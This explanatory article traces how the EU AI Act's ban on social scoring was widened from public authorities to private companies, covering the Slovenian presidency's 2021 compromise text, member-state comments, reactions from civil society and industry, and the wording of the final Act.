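# The extension of the EU AI Act's social-scoring ban to private companies

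## What did the Commission's draft ban, and whom did it leave out?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring. Social scoring means rating people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and treating them worse because of the rating, either in a part of life unrelated to the data or out of proportion to what they did. The ban took effect in February 2025 and applies to companies as well as governments.

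The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on 21 April 2021. The draft banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, which left out companies and other non-state bodies that score people on their own account. Slovenia then took up the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and sent the other member states a compromise text on 29 November 2021. In a note published by the Council, Slovenia told delegations that the ban now covered private actors as well.

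### The tiers of the Act and the path of an EU law

The Commission sorted AI by what people use it for. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, described the result as a pyramid when she presented the draft. She explained in *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference* that most applications, such as spam filters, sit at the bottom and carry no new duties. Chatbots and similar tools come next, and their makers must make clear that users are dealing with a machine. Above them are high-risk systems, which the Act allows if the provider meets requirements on data quality, documentation, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. The banned uses are at the top, and a provider who broke a ban could be fined up to 6 per cent of yearly global turnover.

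The difference between the top two tiers matters greatly to a company that rates people, because the maker of a high-risk system must complete paperwork and testing, while nobody may sell or use a banned one. The Commission put credit scoring in the high-risk tier. It explained in recital 37 (a numbered paragraph in the law's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself) that credit scores determine who gets money, housing, electricity or a telephone contract, and that they can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Small providers that built a credit-scoring system for their own use were exempt from the high-risk requirements.

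In April 2021 all of this was still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council each amend the Commission's text, on what the briefing *Artificial intelligence act* calls an "equal footing". The Council's presidency passes to a new member state every six months, and the government holding it drafts the compromise texts. These texts are not binding, and the Council has a position only once ministers adopt a "general approach", as they did on the AI Act in December 2022. Parliament votes on its own version, and the two then settle a final text with the Commission in negotiations known as trilogues. Because the AI Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, without national laws to carry it out.

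### Article 5(1)(c), piece by piece

Article 5(1)(c) of the Commission draft set out the ban in a single sentence with several conditions. The ban applied only if all of them were met, but only one of the two harms listed at the end was required.

The first condition concerned who did the scoring. Article 5(1)(c) covered the sale, putting into service and use of AI systems "by public authorities or on their behalf", which included private contractors. If a city hired a software firm to rate residents from their fines and late payments, the ban would apply because the firm was scoring for the city. The ban would not apply if the same firm built the same rating from the same kinds of data and sold it to landlords, even though a resident might suffer just as much from it.

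Article 3 of the European Commission's draft defined forty-four terms but not "public authority", so it was unclear whether this condition covered a privatised utility or a publicly funded housing association. It was also debatable whether a vendor that only sold a ready-made scoring product to a ministry was acting on the ministry's behalf.

The ban covered only ratings of the "trustworthiness" of natural persons, so ratings of companies were outside it. The Commission did not define trustworthiness. The rating had to take place "over a certain period of time", but the draft set no minimum length. A one-off check would presumably have fallen outside the ban, but the draft did not specify how long repeated checks had to continue before they counted. The score could be based on social behaviour or on "known or predicted" personal or personality characteristics, so predicting someone's character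 would count as much as recording it.

The ban also required the score to lead to worse treatment of a person or group, in one of two ways. Under the unrelated-context condition, the treatment happened in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a parent with unpaid library fines loses a childcare place. Under the disproportion condition, the treatment was unjustified or too harsh for the behaviour, as when a tenant in municipal housing pays the rent late once and may not apply for another municipal flat for ten years. The ban would apply to the tenant's case even though the data and the treatment both concern municipal housing.

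Neither condition specified who had to treat the person worse. At the press conference, Vestager described a citizen who breaks traffic rules or pays the rent too late and gets a poor social score, which then affects how authorities deal with him "or how banks treat his credit request". The draft's ban covered this example as long as the score came from the state. If the bank had compiled the score itself from the same traffic and rent records, its system would have been high-risk credit scoring, which the draft allowed on conditions. The bank could then have treated his credit request the same way without breaking the ban.

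Recital 17 of the preamble described scoring "for general purpose" that draws on behaviour "in multiple contexts", but neither phrase appeared in Article 5(1)(c). The recital suggested an all-purpose citizen score, while the article could also cover much more limited scoring, provided a public authority was behind it.

### China's system as the model

The all-purpose citizen score people had in mind was China's Social Credit System, a government project announced in 2014 to rate every citizen for good behaviour with digital technology. Recital 17 of the Commission's draft did not mention China, but Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, did so in June 2023, two years after the draft. In a statement quoted by the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, he named social scoring as a risky use of AI, said that China "uses it to control individuals", and presented the European ban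 as the answer. Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025), also traces the idea further back, to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The group distinguished ordinary scoring within one domain from "normative citizen scoring", a general assessment of someone's moral personality across all areas of life. Genicot takes the latter as a clear reference to the Chinese project.

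Genicot calls the reality of China's social credit system "more nuanced" than the popular image of a state that already scores each citizen and grants or denies opportunities accordingly. The system is far from fully implemented, despite what the media usually report. The European ban was thus aimed more at what China had announced than at a system already in operation.

The European Commission's press release listed systems that allow "'social scoring' by governments" among those banned. The ban may have been limited to governments because it was modelled on a government programme. That explanation is plausible, but an earlier version of the text casts doubt on it.

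### The leaked draft had no such limit

*EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) reported on 14 April 2021, a week before the official release, that POLITICO had obtained a draft of the rules. A working version of the regulation also circulated on social networks before the release. It banned general-purpose social scoring "of natural persons, including online", without restricting who did the scoring, so the ban would have applied equally to a bank, a platform or a ministry.

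| Element | Leaked draft | Published Commission draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Anyone | Public authorities, or others on their behalf |
| Breadth | "General purpose" and "large scale" | Neither term in the article |
| Data | Behaviour in multiple contexts, and/or personality characteristics | Social behaviour, or personal or personality characteristics |
| Period | In square brackets, still undecided | "A certain period of time" |
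| Unrelated-context condition | "Systematic" detrimental treatment | Detrimental or unfavourable treatment |
| Disproportion condition | Disproportionate to the gravity of the behaviour | Unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity |

The leaked text let states depart from its bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and indiscriminate surveillance where the law authorised this for public security, but it made no such exception for scoring. A recital also left room for scoring with a "specific legitimate purpose", which lenders and insurers could have cited. The published recital had no equivalent, though a similar exception returned in the final Act.

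The leaked version was unfinished, full of brackets and notes about recitals that needed checking, so it shouldn't be treated as the Commission's settled view. Still, it shows that a ban on scoring by anyone was under consideration inside the Commission, with China already an obvious reference point. Between that version and 21 April, the drafters narrowed the range of scorers the ban covered but loosened nearly every other condition. They may have made the first change because of the second, since a ban on everyone with a looser test would have caught far more ordinary business, but this is a guess that nothing in the published proposal supports.

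### No reason for the limit

The Commission gave no reason for limiting the ban to public authorities, either in recital 17 or in the explanatory memorandum that accompanied the draft. The closest it came was in the memorandum's discussion of a different ban, on manipulation, where it wrote that existing law on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could deal with other manipulative practices that affect adults. One could extend this argument to private scoring, on the theory that companies already had enough rules to follow, but the Commission did not.

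The theory would have been doubtful in any case. The most relevant existing rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. As Genicot explains, it has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Companies deal with their customers mostly through contracts and consent, so the exceptions apply most broadly to private scoring, although companies must still offer safeguards such as human review.

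A better argument for limiting the ban to the public sector would be that people depend more on governments, because they can't switch governments as they can switch banks. The Commission came close to this argument in recital 37, where it observed that people who apply for public benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authorities. But it used the point to justify high-risk duties for benefit systems. In the same recital, it noted that private credit scores control access to housing and electricity, so dependence does not separate the two sectors as neatly as the draft did.

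The harms that the Commission listed in recital 17 gave even less support for limiting the ban to public authorities, because a company's score can also lead to discrimination, the exclusion of whole groups and damage to dignity. The Commission had no general policy of exempting businesses from Article 5, since the neighbouring bans on subliminal manipulation and on exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people applied to everybody, public or private.

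### Objections before the Slovenian text

The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) criticised the draft on 18 June, within two months of its release. It came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies complained that the Commission had attached so many criteria to the bans in Article 5 that the bans "could turn out to be meaningless in practice". Their examples included the limit to public authorities and the vague wording of the two harm conditions.

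The two bodies argued against the limit on the ground that private companies, "notably social media and cloud service providers", can process vast amounts of personal data and carry out social scoring. They wanted the law to prohibit "any type of social scoring". Their argument rested on what companies could do, and they did not name one that was scoring people in the banned sense. They also objected to the requirement of "a certain period of time", so their proposal went beyond extending the ban to private companies. They noted, however, that the EU's data protection rules for the police already severely limited, or even in practice prohibited, social scoring in law enforcement. If that is right, the Commission's ban added least in one of the areas where state scoring would be most frightening.

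The EDPB and EDPS also pointed out that the Commission had left AI that sets insurance premiums off its high-risk list. An insurer that scored its customers on its own behalf would therefore have faced neither the ban nor the high-risk requirements, only whatever older law applied.

In September 2021 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, also recommended extending the ban to private organisations, as well as to semi-public bodies. Its opinion called the scoring of people's trustworthiness wholly inappropriate no matter who does it (EESC, 2021). Including semi-public bodies would have settled some of the doubtful cases that the undefined term "public authority" left open. In its press release *AI in Europe*, the committee warned that the practice could gain ground in Europe as it had in China. Among the private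 uses it wanted to rule out was scoring to decide whether someone is eligible for a loan or a mortgage.

That example was risky because, read literally, it would have banned a practice that lenders use every day and that the Commission had deliberately allowed as high-risk. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the EESC's opinion, was more careful. She wanted the Act to separate social scoring from acceptable evaluation for a certain purpose, and to treat an evaluation as social scoring when the information used "is not reasonably relevant or proportionate". Under her test, a lender could consider income and repayment history, but presumably not traffic fines. The test is close to the unrelated-context condition that the draft already applied to public authorities, but it would have covered banks too.

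## What did the Slovenian text change, and what reasons were given?

By the time the EESC adopted its opinion in September 2021, national officials had been going through the Commission draft for five months. They met in the Council's Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, which examines digital laws before ministers see them. Portugal chaired the meetings from April to June, and Slovenia took over in July.

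### From the first meetings to the text of 29 November

Slovenia convened the working party eight times between 6 July and 16 November to discuss the Act. The Commission presented the whole proposal in detail, and the delegations gave their preliminary views. Slovenia also held five online workshops for experts from the national capitals, plus one on policing and justice. On 15 October, telecoms ministers discussed the Act for half a day by video conference. In its progress report of 22 November, the presidency wrote that the ministers supported a single law for all sectors but wanted more work on its scope, its definitions and the burden on small firms. The report mentions no discussion of social scoring at that meeting.

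In October the presidency also asked the delegations for written comments and drafting suggestions on the first 29 articles by the 26th. The progress report dates this request to 5 October and the Slovenian text dates it to 12 October, so the delegations had either three weeks or two. Slovakia complained that the deadline was too short for so many articles, and sent comments without proposed wording. The Netherlands urged the presidency to put quality before speed. The presidency counted replies from 18 member states.

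The presidency described the extension in the progress report of 22 November, so it had decided on the change less than four weeks after the deadline. It also wrote in the report, in square brackets and in the past tense, that it had presented the new text at a meeting on 30 November, which was still eight days away. Telecoms ministers were due to take stock of Slovenia's work on 3 December, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency’s work*. The text that went to delegations on 29 November covered only Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes in full, because the presidency had run out of time for Articles 8 to 22.

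### The old and the new wording

The presidency made three important changes to the social-scoring ban. It removed the words that limited the ban to public authorities, removed "trustworthiness" as the thing being rated, and added a sentence to recital 17 to protect lawful evaluation.

| Passage | Commission draft | Slovenian text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(c): who scores | "by public authorities or on their behalf" | No limit |
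| Article 5(1)(c): what the system rates | "the trustworthiness of natural persons" | "natural persons" |
| Recital 17: who scores | Public authorities, or others on their behalf | Public authorities or private actors |
| Recital 17: lawful evaluation | Nothing | The ban "should not affect" lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |

The presidency left the rest of the test alone, including the two harm conditions.

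Plain-text copies of the Slovenian text can mislead readers about these changes. The presidency marked additions in bold and deletions with strikethrough, and both changes to Article 5(1)(c) in the table are deletions. Without the strikethrough, the provision looks exactly as the Commission wrote it, and a reader could easily conclude that the ban still covered only public authorities. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch on the day the text went out, notes that the original contains strikethrough. A week later, *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* (Malgieri and Tiani, 2021) confirmed both deletions. Both phrases are also absent from the clean text that the Council prepared a year later for its general approach.

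That later text also lacks the words "for general purpose" in recital 17 and the word "whole" before "groups" in the article. Slovenia may have cut these words too, but France or Czechia could equally have cut them when they revised the text afterwards.

Slovenia extended the ban to companies by changing Article 5(1)(c) so that it no longer specified who did the scoring. This also removed the need to decide whether borderline cases, such as a privatised utility, counted as public authorities.

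Deleting "trustworthiness" could matter nearly as much. Under the Commission draft, a city that rated its residents could have argued that its score measured something else, such as civic engagement or the likelihood of needing help. Under the Slovenian text, any evaluation or classification of people could qualify. Schools, employers, shops and insurers evaluate or classify people all the time, so the ban now relied mainly on the two harm conditions to separate banned scoring from ordinary business. The presidency did not mention the deletion in its list of main changes or in the progress report, although it broadened the ban for public authorities as well as companies.

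The Slovenian presidency wrote in a recital that the ban should not affect "lawful evaluation practices of natural persons done for one or more ...". Because the sentence is in a recital, a company could use it to argue for a narrow reading of the ban but could not rely on it as an exemption. The leaked draft of April 2021 had contained a similar exception. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) treat the sentence in *Proposed EU AI Act* as a clarification of the extension to the private sector, though they find it confusing.

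Two changes elsewhere in the text also affected companies that score people. The presidency narrowed the definition of an AI system to cover only systems that work out how to reach a goal by "learning, reasoning or modelling", to keep traditional software out of the Act. A firm that added up penalty points with a fixed formula might have escaped the ban, even if it treated its customers the same way. The presidency also added insurance to the list of high-risk uses, which closed the gap that the EDPB and EDPS had pointed out in June.

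### A rating sold to landlords

An invented case shows the difference between the two versions. An online marketplace for second-hand goods uses a machine-learning model to rate its users on two years of conduct, including cancelled sales, slow replies, rude messages and complaints from buyers. It sells the ratings to landlords, and one landlord rejects an applicant because of her low rating.

Under the Commission draft, the ban would not have applied to the marketplace, however unfair the result, because it is a private company rating people on its own behalf. The system might not even have been high-risk, unless the rating counted as a credit score.

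Under the Slovenian text, the marketplace's private status no longer matters. It evaluates natural persons over a period of time, using what is very probably social behaviour. The applicant then loses a flat because of how she behaved when selling old furniture. It would be hard to argue that housing and second-hand sales are related contexts, so the unrelated-context condition is met and the marketplace may not run the system for this purpose. Giving the trust score another name would not change this.

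The marketplace would probably point to the lawful-evaluation sentence and argue that screening tenants is a specific and lawful purpose. This defence seems weak, because a recital cannot cancel a condition in the article, and the ban targets this transfer of data from one part of life to another. A company that rated tenants only on whether they had paid their rent would have a much stronger case. The data and the treatment would both concern renting, so only the disproportion condition could apply, and a landlord who turns away someone with a year of unpaid rent is probably not acting disproportionately.

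It is less clear whether the landlord would break the ban too. The Commission draft defined a user as someone who uses an AI system "under its authority", and a landlord who only receives a number by email may not be using the system. This might not matter much to the applicant, since the ban would already stop the marketplace from producing the rating.

### The stated reason

The presidency gave almost no reason for the extension. In the list of main changes at the front of the Slovenian text, it wrote only that the ban now applied "also to private actors". In the progress report a week earlier, it wrote that it had made the change "in order not [to] limit this practice only to the public sector". "This practice" literally refers to social scoring, but the presidency must have meant the ban, in which case the clause only restates the change.

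The presidency did explain some of its other changes in the same documents. It justified the exclusion of national security by citing the EU treaty, under which security remains each country's responsibility, and it explained why it had narrowed the definition of AI. It also gave a reason for adding insurance to the high-risk list, warning in a recital quoted by Kazim and colleagues that poorly designed systems for setting premiums or assessing claims can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. But it gave no reason for protecting people in a vulnerable economic situation from manipulation, so the lack of a reason for the social-scoring extension may not be significant. When the text went to ministers for the general approach in late 2022, the extension again appeared in the accompanying note without a reason.

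Recital 17 comes closest to a justification. The presidency added private actors to the Commission's sentence about discrimination and exclusion, thereby attributing the same harms to scoring by companies. But it did not spell out the argument or give an example of a company that scored people this way.

Malgieri and Tiani suggested another motive. They wrote that the Council's amendments to Article 5 "might be a first reaction" to complaints from many commentators that the Commission was too soft on companies that manipulate consumers. They were outside observers interpreting several changes together, and the presidency cited no such critics. Its progress report listed the opinions of the data protection bodies and the EESC, which had both asked for the extension, but only as steps in the procedure.

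### What the member states had asked for

The delegations gave fuller arguments in their written comments. The Council's secretariat compiled the replies of 17 member states in a consolidated table of comments (2021) dated 18 November, eleven days before the Slovenian text. It later released the table with some passages blacked out. In the visible passages, eight countries comment on the social-scoring ban, and two of them, Slovakia and Austria, ask for the ban to cover private actors.

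Slovakia did not see a "legitimate and justified purpose" in exempting private operators, which left the Commission to justify the exemption. It also warned that the draft was inconsistent, because public authorities could obtain AI results from private operators that they would be barred from producing themselves.

In the landlord example, this could happen if a city housing office bought the marketplace's ratings. Under the Commission draft, the office may not build such a rating system or hire a firm to run one. But the marketplace had already made the ratings for its own business, so the office could argue that nobody had scored applicants on its behalf. It could then reject applicants based on scores that it could not legally have calculated itself.

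A court might not have accepted this. If the office bought ratings regularly, or told the marketplace what it wanted to know, a judge could well have found that the company was working on the city's behalf. Because the Commission had not defined the phrase, the gap was uncertain but still serious enough to worry about.

Still, this argument doesn't require a general ban on private scoring. The legislators could have closed the gap by forbidding authorities to buy or act on such scores, and Slovakia asked for "adequate safeguards" on this point. A marketplace that sold its ratings only to private landlords wouldn't create this problem. The case for banning that business too depends on Slovakia's other point, that there is no good reason to treat private operators differently.

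Austria called the restriction to public authorities too narrow and wanted the ban to cover private actors, for example "a provider of a gatekeeper platform service". Gatekeepers are very large online platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The data protection bodies had given similar examples in June, naming social media and cloud providers. Unlike Slovakia, Austria also proposed wording, which went further than Slovenia's eventual text. Austria wanted to delete both harm conditions and require only disadvantage and discrimination, so it would no longer have mattered whether two contexts were related.

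Czechia had the opposite concern. It wrote that the vague wording of the two harm conditions could catch many applications that aim "not to harm but rightfully distinguish customers". This was an odd objection to the Commission draft, which did not cover private firms that scored their own customers, but it became much stronger once the ban was extended to them. A shop that offers discounts to loyal buyers treats everyone else less favourably, and it is unclear from the article alone when this becomes unjustified. Czechia had asked for more precise harm conditions, but the presidency did not provide them. It may have added the lawful-evaluation sentence to meet the concern, but no delegation visibly proposed that sentence, and the presidency did not explain where it came from.

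Shortly before Slovenia widened the ban, several other governments had asked it to clarify what the ban meant. Finland called the concept of social scoring unclear. Belgium wrote that the language of the draft and the examples in the Commission's presentations were not always clear enough. Estonia was still analysing the provision. Poland supported it as it stood but complained that the terms used across Article 5 were too vague to apply. Spain wanted only to delete the word "whole". Denmark did not comment on scoring in particular but thought that the categories in Article 5 were very broad and should target only practices that existing law did not already address.

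A second table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), contains comments from Hungary and Ireland and additional ones from France, but none of the visible ones concern social scoring. Together the two tables cover 19 member states, one more than the presidency counted, perhaps because one reply came in late. Both tables have redactions, and one redacted passage in the first concerns the social-scoring ban. It appears between the comments of Poland and Slovakia, and because the countries are in a fixed order, it may well be Bulgaria's. A third government could therefore have supported the extension, or one could have opposed it. Delegations may also have said more in the working party's meetings.

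The written comments probably influenced the drafters, though nobody has documented this for social scoring. The presidency wrote that it had drawn on the submissions. Austria had proposed protecting people who are vulnerable because of their "social or economic situation", and Spain had wanted the bans on manipulation to cover harm that is "reasonably likely". Slovenia adopted both phrases in the neighbouring bans. It could easily have taken the extension to private actors from Austria or Slovakia in the same way.

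Slovakia and Austria also objected that the ban on live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places covered only law enforcement. Slovakia repeated its argument about scoring almost word for word, including the warning that authorities could get from private operators what they could not produce themselves. Sweden noticed the same imbalance but concluded that the police should be allowed to do at least as much as private users. In the Slovenian text, the biometric ban still applied only to law enforcement and those acting on its behalf, and the presidency did not explain why private companies should be subject to one ban but not the other.

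## How was the change received, and how did it reach the final Act?

Telecoms ministers met on 3 December 2021, four days after the Slovenian text went out. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 December 2021* (2021) quotes Boštjan Koritnik, the Slovenian minister for public administration, as judging "from the initial reactions" that the work was heading in the right direction. Koritnik singled out the Act's scope, its definitions and the requirements for high-risk systems, and did not mention social scoring. *Meeting of the Telecom Council 3 December 2021* (2021), from Hungary's Permanent Representation to the EU, reports that many ministers welcomed the presidency's work but stressed that new rules should not hamper innovation or add administrative burdens. Some of them may have had the wider ban in mind, but neither account links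 these concerns to it.

Agence Europe gave the extension one sentence in its preview of the meeting. It reported complaints from governments only about other things, such as the cost to small firms and a requirement that training data be "error-free and complete", which some governments thought almost impossible to meet.

### Civil society had asked for more

On 30 November 2021, the day after the Slovenian text went out, 114 organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, published a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. They asked the legislators to extend the social-scoring ban to private actors and to delete "trustworthiness", both of which Slovenia had just done. They also wanted to delete the condition that the scoring take place "over a certain period of time", which Slovenia had kept. ANEC, which represents consumers in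 technical standard-setting, helped draft the statement.

The statement responded to the Commission draft, not the Slovenian text, and an earlier version sent to prospective signatories already contained the demand about private actors. It shows that campaigners widely supported the extension, but not that they influenced it.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, responded to the Slovenian text a few months later in *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*. It welcomed the extension and the end of the "trustworthiness" test, and noted that it had called for the change. EDRi also credited the Slovenian text with removing "general purposes", so Slovenia, not France or Czechia, probably cut this phrase from recital 17. But EDRi doubted that the ban would cover the many scoring systems already harming people, including in social welfare.

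The Commission draft already applied to welfare offices because they are public authorities. EDRi's doubt was about the ban's other conditions, which the extension did not change. That doubt persisted into January 2025, when 21 organisations asked the Commission to clarify that the ban covered existing scoring in Europe, "especially in welfare and migration procedures", as Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights* reported.

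EDRi listed the extension among the "small shifts" it praised, but wrote more about surveillance. It objected that Slovenia had excluded national security from the Act, kept wide exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification, and dropped some police data analysis from the high-risk list. Statewatch also led with biometric surveillance when it published the text.

Academic commentators had similar priorities. Kazim and colleagues commented mainly on national security, research and manipulation. They also found the new exemption for general-purpose AI confusing, since almost every controversial system is built on such a model. Malgieri and Tiani warned that this exemption could open gaps in protection. They were more positive about the scoring ban, which they thought might be a response to critics. But those critics had complained about the manipulation of consumers, so their complaints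 better explain the changes to the neighbouring bans on manipulation than the change to the scoring ban.

### Does the lawful-evaluation sentence contradict the ban?

Kazim and colleagues made one legal criticism of the scoring ban, writing that the recital's sentence on lawful evaluation "reintroduces the ambiguity". They took the sentence to refer to social scoring that the Act covers but could still be lawful. They did not think this was possible, because Article 5 covers only scoring that leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.

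This argument leaves out a condition. The ban covers detrimental treatment only if it happens in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate. Suppose a bank uses machine learning to score applicants on five years of loan repayments, and turns down a man who has defaulted twice. The refusal is detrimental to him, but the data and the decision both concern credit, and refusing a third loan after two defaults is hardly disproportionate. The bank's unfavourable evaluation is therefore lawful, and the sentence can refer to cases like this without contradicting the ban.

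On this reading, though, the sentence adds very little, because the bank would be outside the ban anyway. In a borderline case, where the sentence might help, it becomes circular. Suppose the bank also lowers applicants' scores when their friends on a social network have defaulted. To rely on the sentence, the bank would have to show that its scoring is lawful, which includes complying with the AI Act and therefore with the ban itself. A court would still have to ask whether the contexts are related and whether the treatment is justified. Kazim and colleagues were right that the sentence leaves the law unclear, but the reason is that it is circular, not that it is contradictory.

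Genicot argues that a "specific purpose" is not enough to protect a company, because the disproportion condition does not depend on how many purposes a score has. A score with one clear purpose can still lead to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The unrelated-context condition can also apply to a single-purpose score if, for example, a lender uses data that has little to do with credit. The Commission later took a similar view in its guidelines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines protect evaluation for a legitimate purpose where any resulting harm is justified and proportionate.

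The sentence in the recital may have been more useful as reassurance. Kazim and colleagues thought the extension appeared to cover even the analysis of customers for marketing. A company lawyer who read only the first half of Article 5(1)(c) could well have been alarmed, and the recital indicated that the legislators did not mean to ban ordinary assessments.

### Lenders, platforms and a late objection

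In early 2022, ActuIA, a French news outlet on AI, wrote that the financial sector "could be impacted" by the ban, because lenders calculate interest rates from the probability of repayment. This seems unlikely for an ordinary loan, because a borrower's repayment record comes from the same context as the loan, and charging more for a higher risk is not obviously unjustified.

ActuIA also presented the new wording on people's "social or economic situation" as part of the scoring ban, when it belonged to the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The law firm Sidley made the same mistake. This may have made the scoring ban look more threatening to lenders than it was, since a ban on exploiting someone's economic situation sounds much more relevant to lending.

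Sidley's *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* was otherwise calm about the change. The firm told businesses that lawful evaluation remained permitted and that they could still use AI to assess whether a person's finances qualified them for insurance, which would count as a high-risk use. To explain social scoring, it described a system in which everyone starts with a score, loses points for an unpaid speeding fine and gains them for cycling to work. A high score might bring special public benefits. This example is essentially a government programme, so a company reading it could easily have concluded that the extension had little to do with its own business.

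Companies had the chance to object to the extension. *Highlights from the Past Week*, a digest from eco, a German association of internet companies, listed it first among the Slovenian changes within about a week of the ministers' meeting. But banks and credit bureaus do not appear to have commented publicly on it. It is less clear whether insurers did, or whether any consumer group responded to the Slovenian text in particular.

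The banks did lobby on other parts of the Act. FinTech Futures' *Regulate or ban* describes feedback in which the European Banking Federation worried that national authorities would supervise credit scoring unevenly. The EESC feared that credit scoring by private firms could lead to "mission creep" and end with public bodies using social scoring. This is another argument for covering companies. It resembles Slovakia's point about authorities obtaining scores from private operators, except that the EESC feared a gradual spread.

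The European Banking Federation later joined credit bureaus, leasing companies and other lenders in a statement on the definition of AI, *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2023). They wanted legislators to safeguard existing credit-scoring operations. The definition was arguably a better target for them than the ban. If a scoring method does not count as AI, neither the ban nor the high-risk requirements apply to it, so there is no need to settle which contexts are related.

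The clearest objection to the extension came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in January 2023, more than a year after the Slovenian text. Grady (2023), in *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, argued that the change would hurt consumers. He wrote that companies already use scores to assess creditworthiness, evaluate employees and remove hateful content, and that users benefit. He added that existing EU law, especially the Digital Services Act, already dealt with private profiling.

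The ban would not have applied to most of Grady's examples. Credit scoring remained a permitted high-risk use. Genicot points out that ratings of drivers and holiday flats are sums of customers' opinions and do not involve AI. Grady quoted the first part of recital 17 but not its last sentence, which protects lawful evaluation, and he did not discuss the two harm conditions. The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, so it would not help someone whose employer or insurer had scored them unfairly.

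Two of Grady's examples are harder to dismiss. The streaming platform Twitch bans users for offences committed offline, and Match Group, the owner of Tinder and other dating services, bans people across all its brands for behaviour unrelated to dating. Both companies punish people in one part of life for what they did in another, which is what the unrelated-context condition describes, and many users would probably be glad of it. A ban after one serious offence is hardly a rating over a period of time, and Grady did not say that AI made these decisions. But if a dating company used AI to build a risk score from years of conduct elsewhere, it would have to argue that violence in other settings is related to safety on a date. It would have a good case, but the article gives no guidance on how closely related the contexts must be.

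### From Slovenia's text to the general approach

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and concentrated on the parts that Slovenia had not reached. It redrafted Articles 8 to 85 and presented the first complete compromise text on 17 June. Czechia followed in July and circulated its fourth compromise text in October. The only new changes listed for Article 5 concerned biometric identification. Recital 17 still named private actors and contained the lawful-evaluation sentence.

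By then the recital called for a ban on systems "entailing such unacceptable scoring practices", whereas the Commission had written "such AI systems". The new phrase supports a narrower reading, in which scoring people is unacceptable only when it has certain consequences.

The extension of the scoring ban seems to have gone through more smoothly than Slovenia's other change for companies that score people, which added insurance to the high-risk list. The insurance entry was later dropped, and Czechia had to "reinsert" some insurance uses in October 2022. The version that went to ministers covered only life and health insurance.

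The member states' permanent representatives agreed unanimously on 18 November to send the Czech presidency's final text to ministers, who adopted it as the general approach on 6 December 2022. The unanimous agreement covered the whole law, so it does not prove that every government liked this clause. Czechia had called the harm conditions too vague a year earlier, but both conditions remained in the text after it held the presidency for the last five months of drafting.

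### Parliament, the trilogue and the final text

Parliament reached the same result separately. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated new compromise amendments on 24 February 2023, and Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, reported that these extended the ban to private entities. He still described social scoring as a "pervasive population control system employed in parts of China", even though the ban was moving away from that model. Parliament kept the extension in the position it adopted in June 2023.

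Both institutions therefore entered the trilogue wanting to cover companies, so they had nothing to settle on that point. They reached a provisional deal in December 2023. The Council's summary, reposted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), lists social scoring among the banned uses. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024.

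The table follows Slovenia's three changes through these stages. Bertuzzi and Genicot report only the first of them for Parliament.

| Stage | Private actors | "Trustworthiness" | Lawful-evaluation sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian text, November 2021 | Added | Deleted | Added |
| Fourth Czech text, October 2022 | Covered | Deleted | Kept |
| General approach, December 2022 | Covered | Absent | Kept |
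| Parliament, February to June 2023 | Covered | Not reported | Not reported |
| Provisional deal, December 2023 | Not specified in the summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Final Act, June 2024 | Covered | Absent | Kept, reworded |

The final Article 5(1)(c) keeps the structure of the Slovenian text and also does not specify who does the scoring. It covers the evaluation or classification of "natural persons or groups of persons", based on characteristics that may be "known, inferred or predicted". Recital 31, which replaced recital 17, explicitly refers to social scoring "by public or private actors" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 31*).

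The word "inferred" was missing from the recital in the general approach, so it probably came from Parliament or the trilogue. It closes a possible gap. Without it, a company that worked out from someone's purchases that she was impulsive might have argued that this was neither a known fact about her nor a prediction.

The negotiators also reworded the lawful-evaluation sentence. The general approach protected evaluation for "one or more specific purpose in compliance with the law", while the final recital protects evaluation for "a specific purpose in accordance with Union and national law". A firm that sells one score to lenders, landlords and employers could have relied on "one or more", but would find it harder to rely on the final text. The reference to Union law also makes it plain that the sentence is circular, since the AI Act is itself Union law.

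The final Act kept the phrase "over a certain period of time", which the data protection bodies and the civil society groups had opposed. It also kept both harm conditions, which Austria had wanted to delete, so its ban is much narrower than the one on "any type of social scoring" that the data protection bodies had proposed in 2021.

### Who gets the credit

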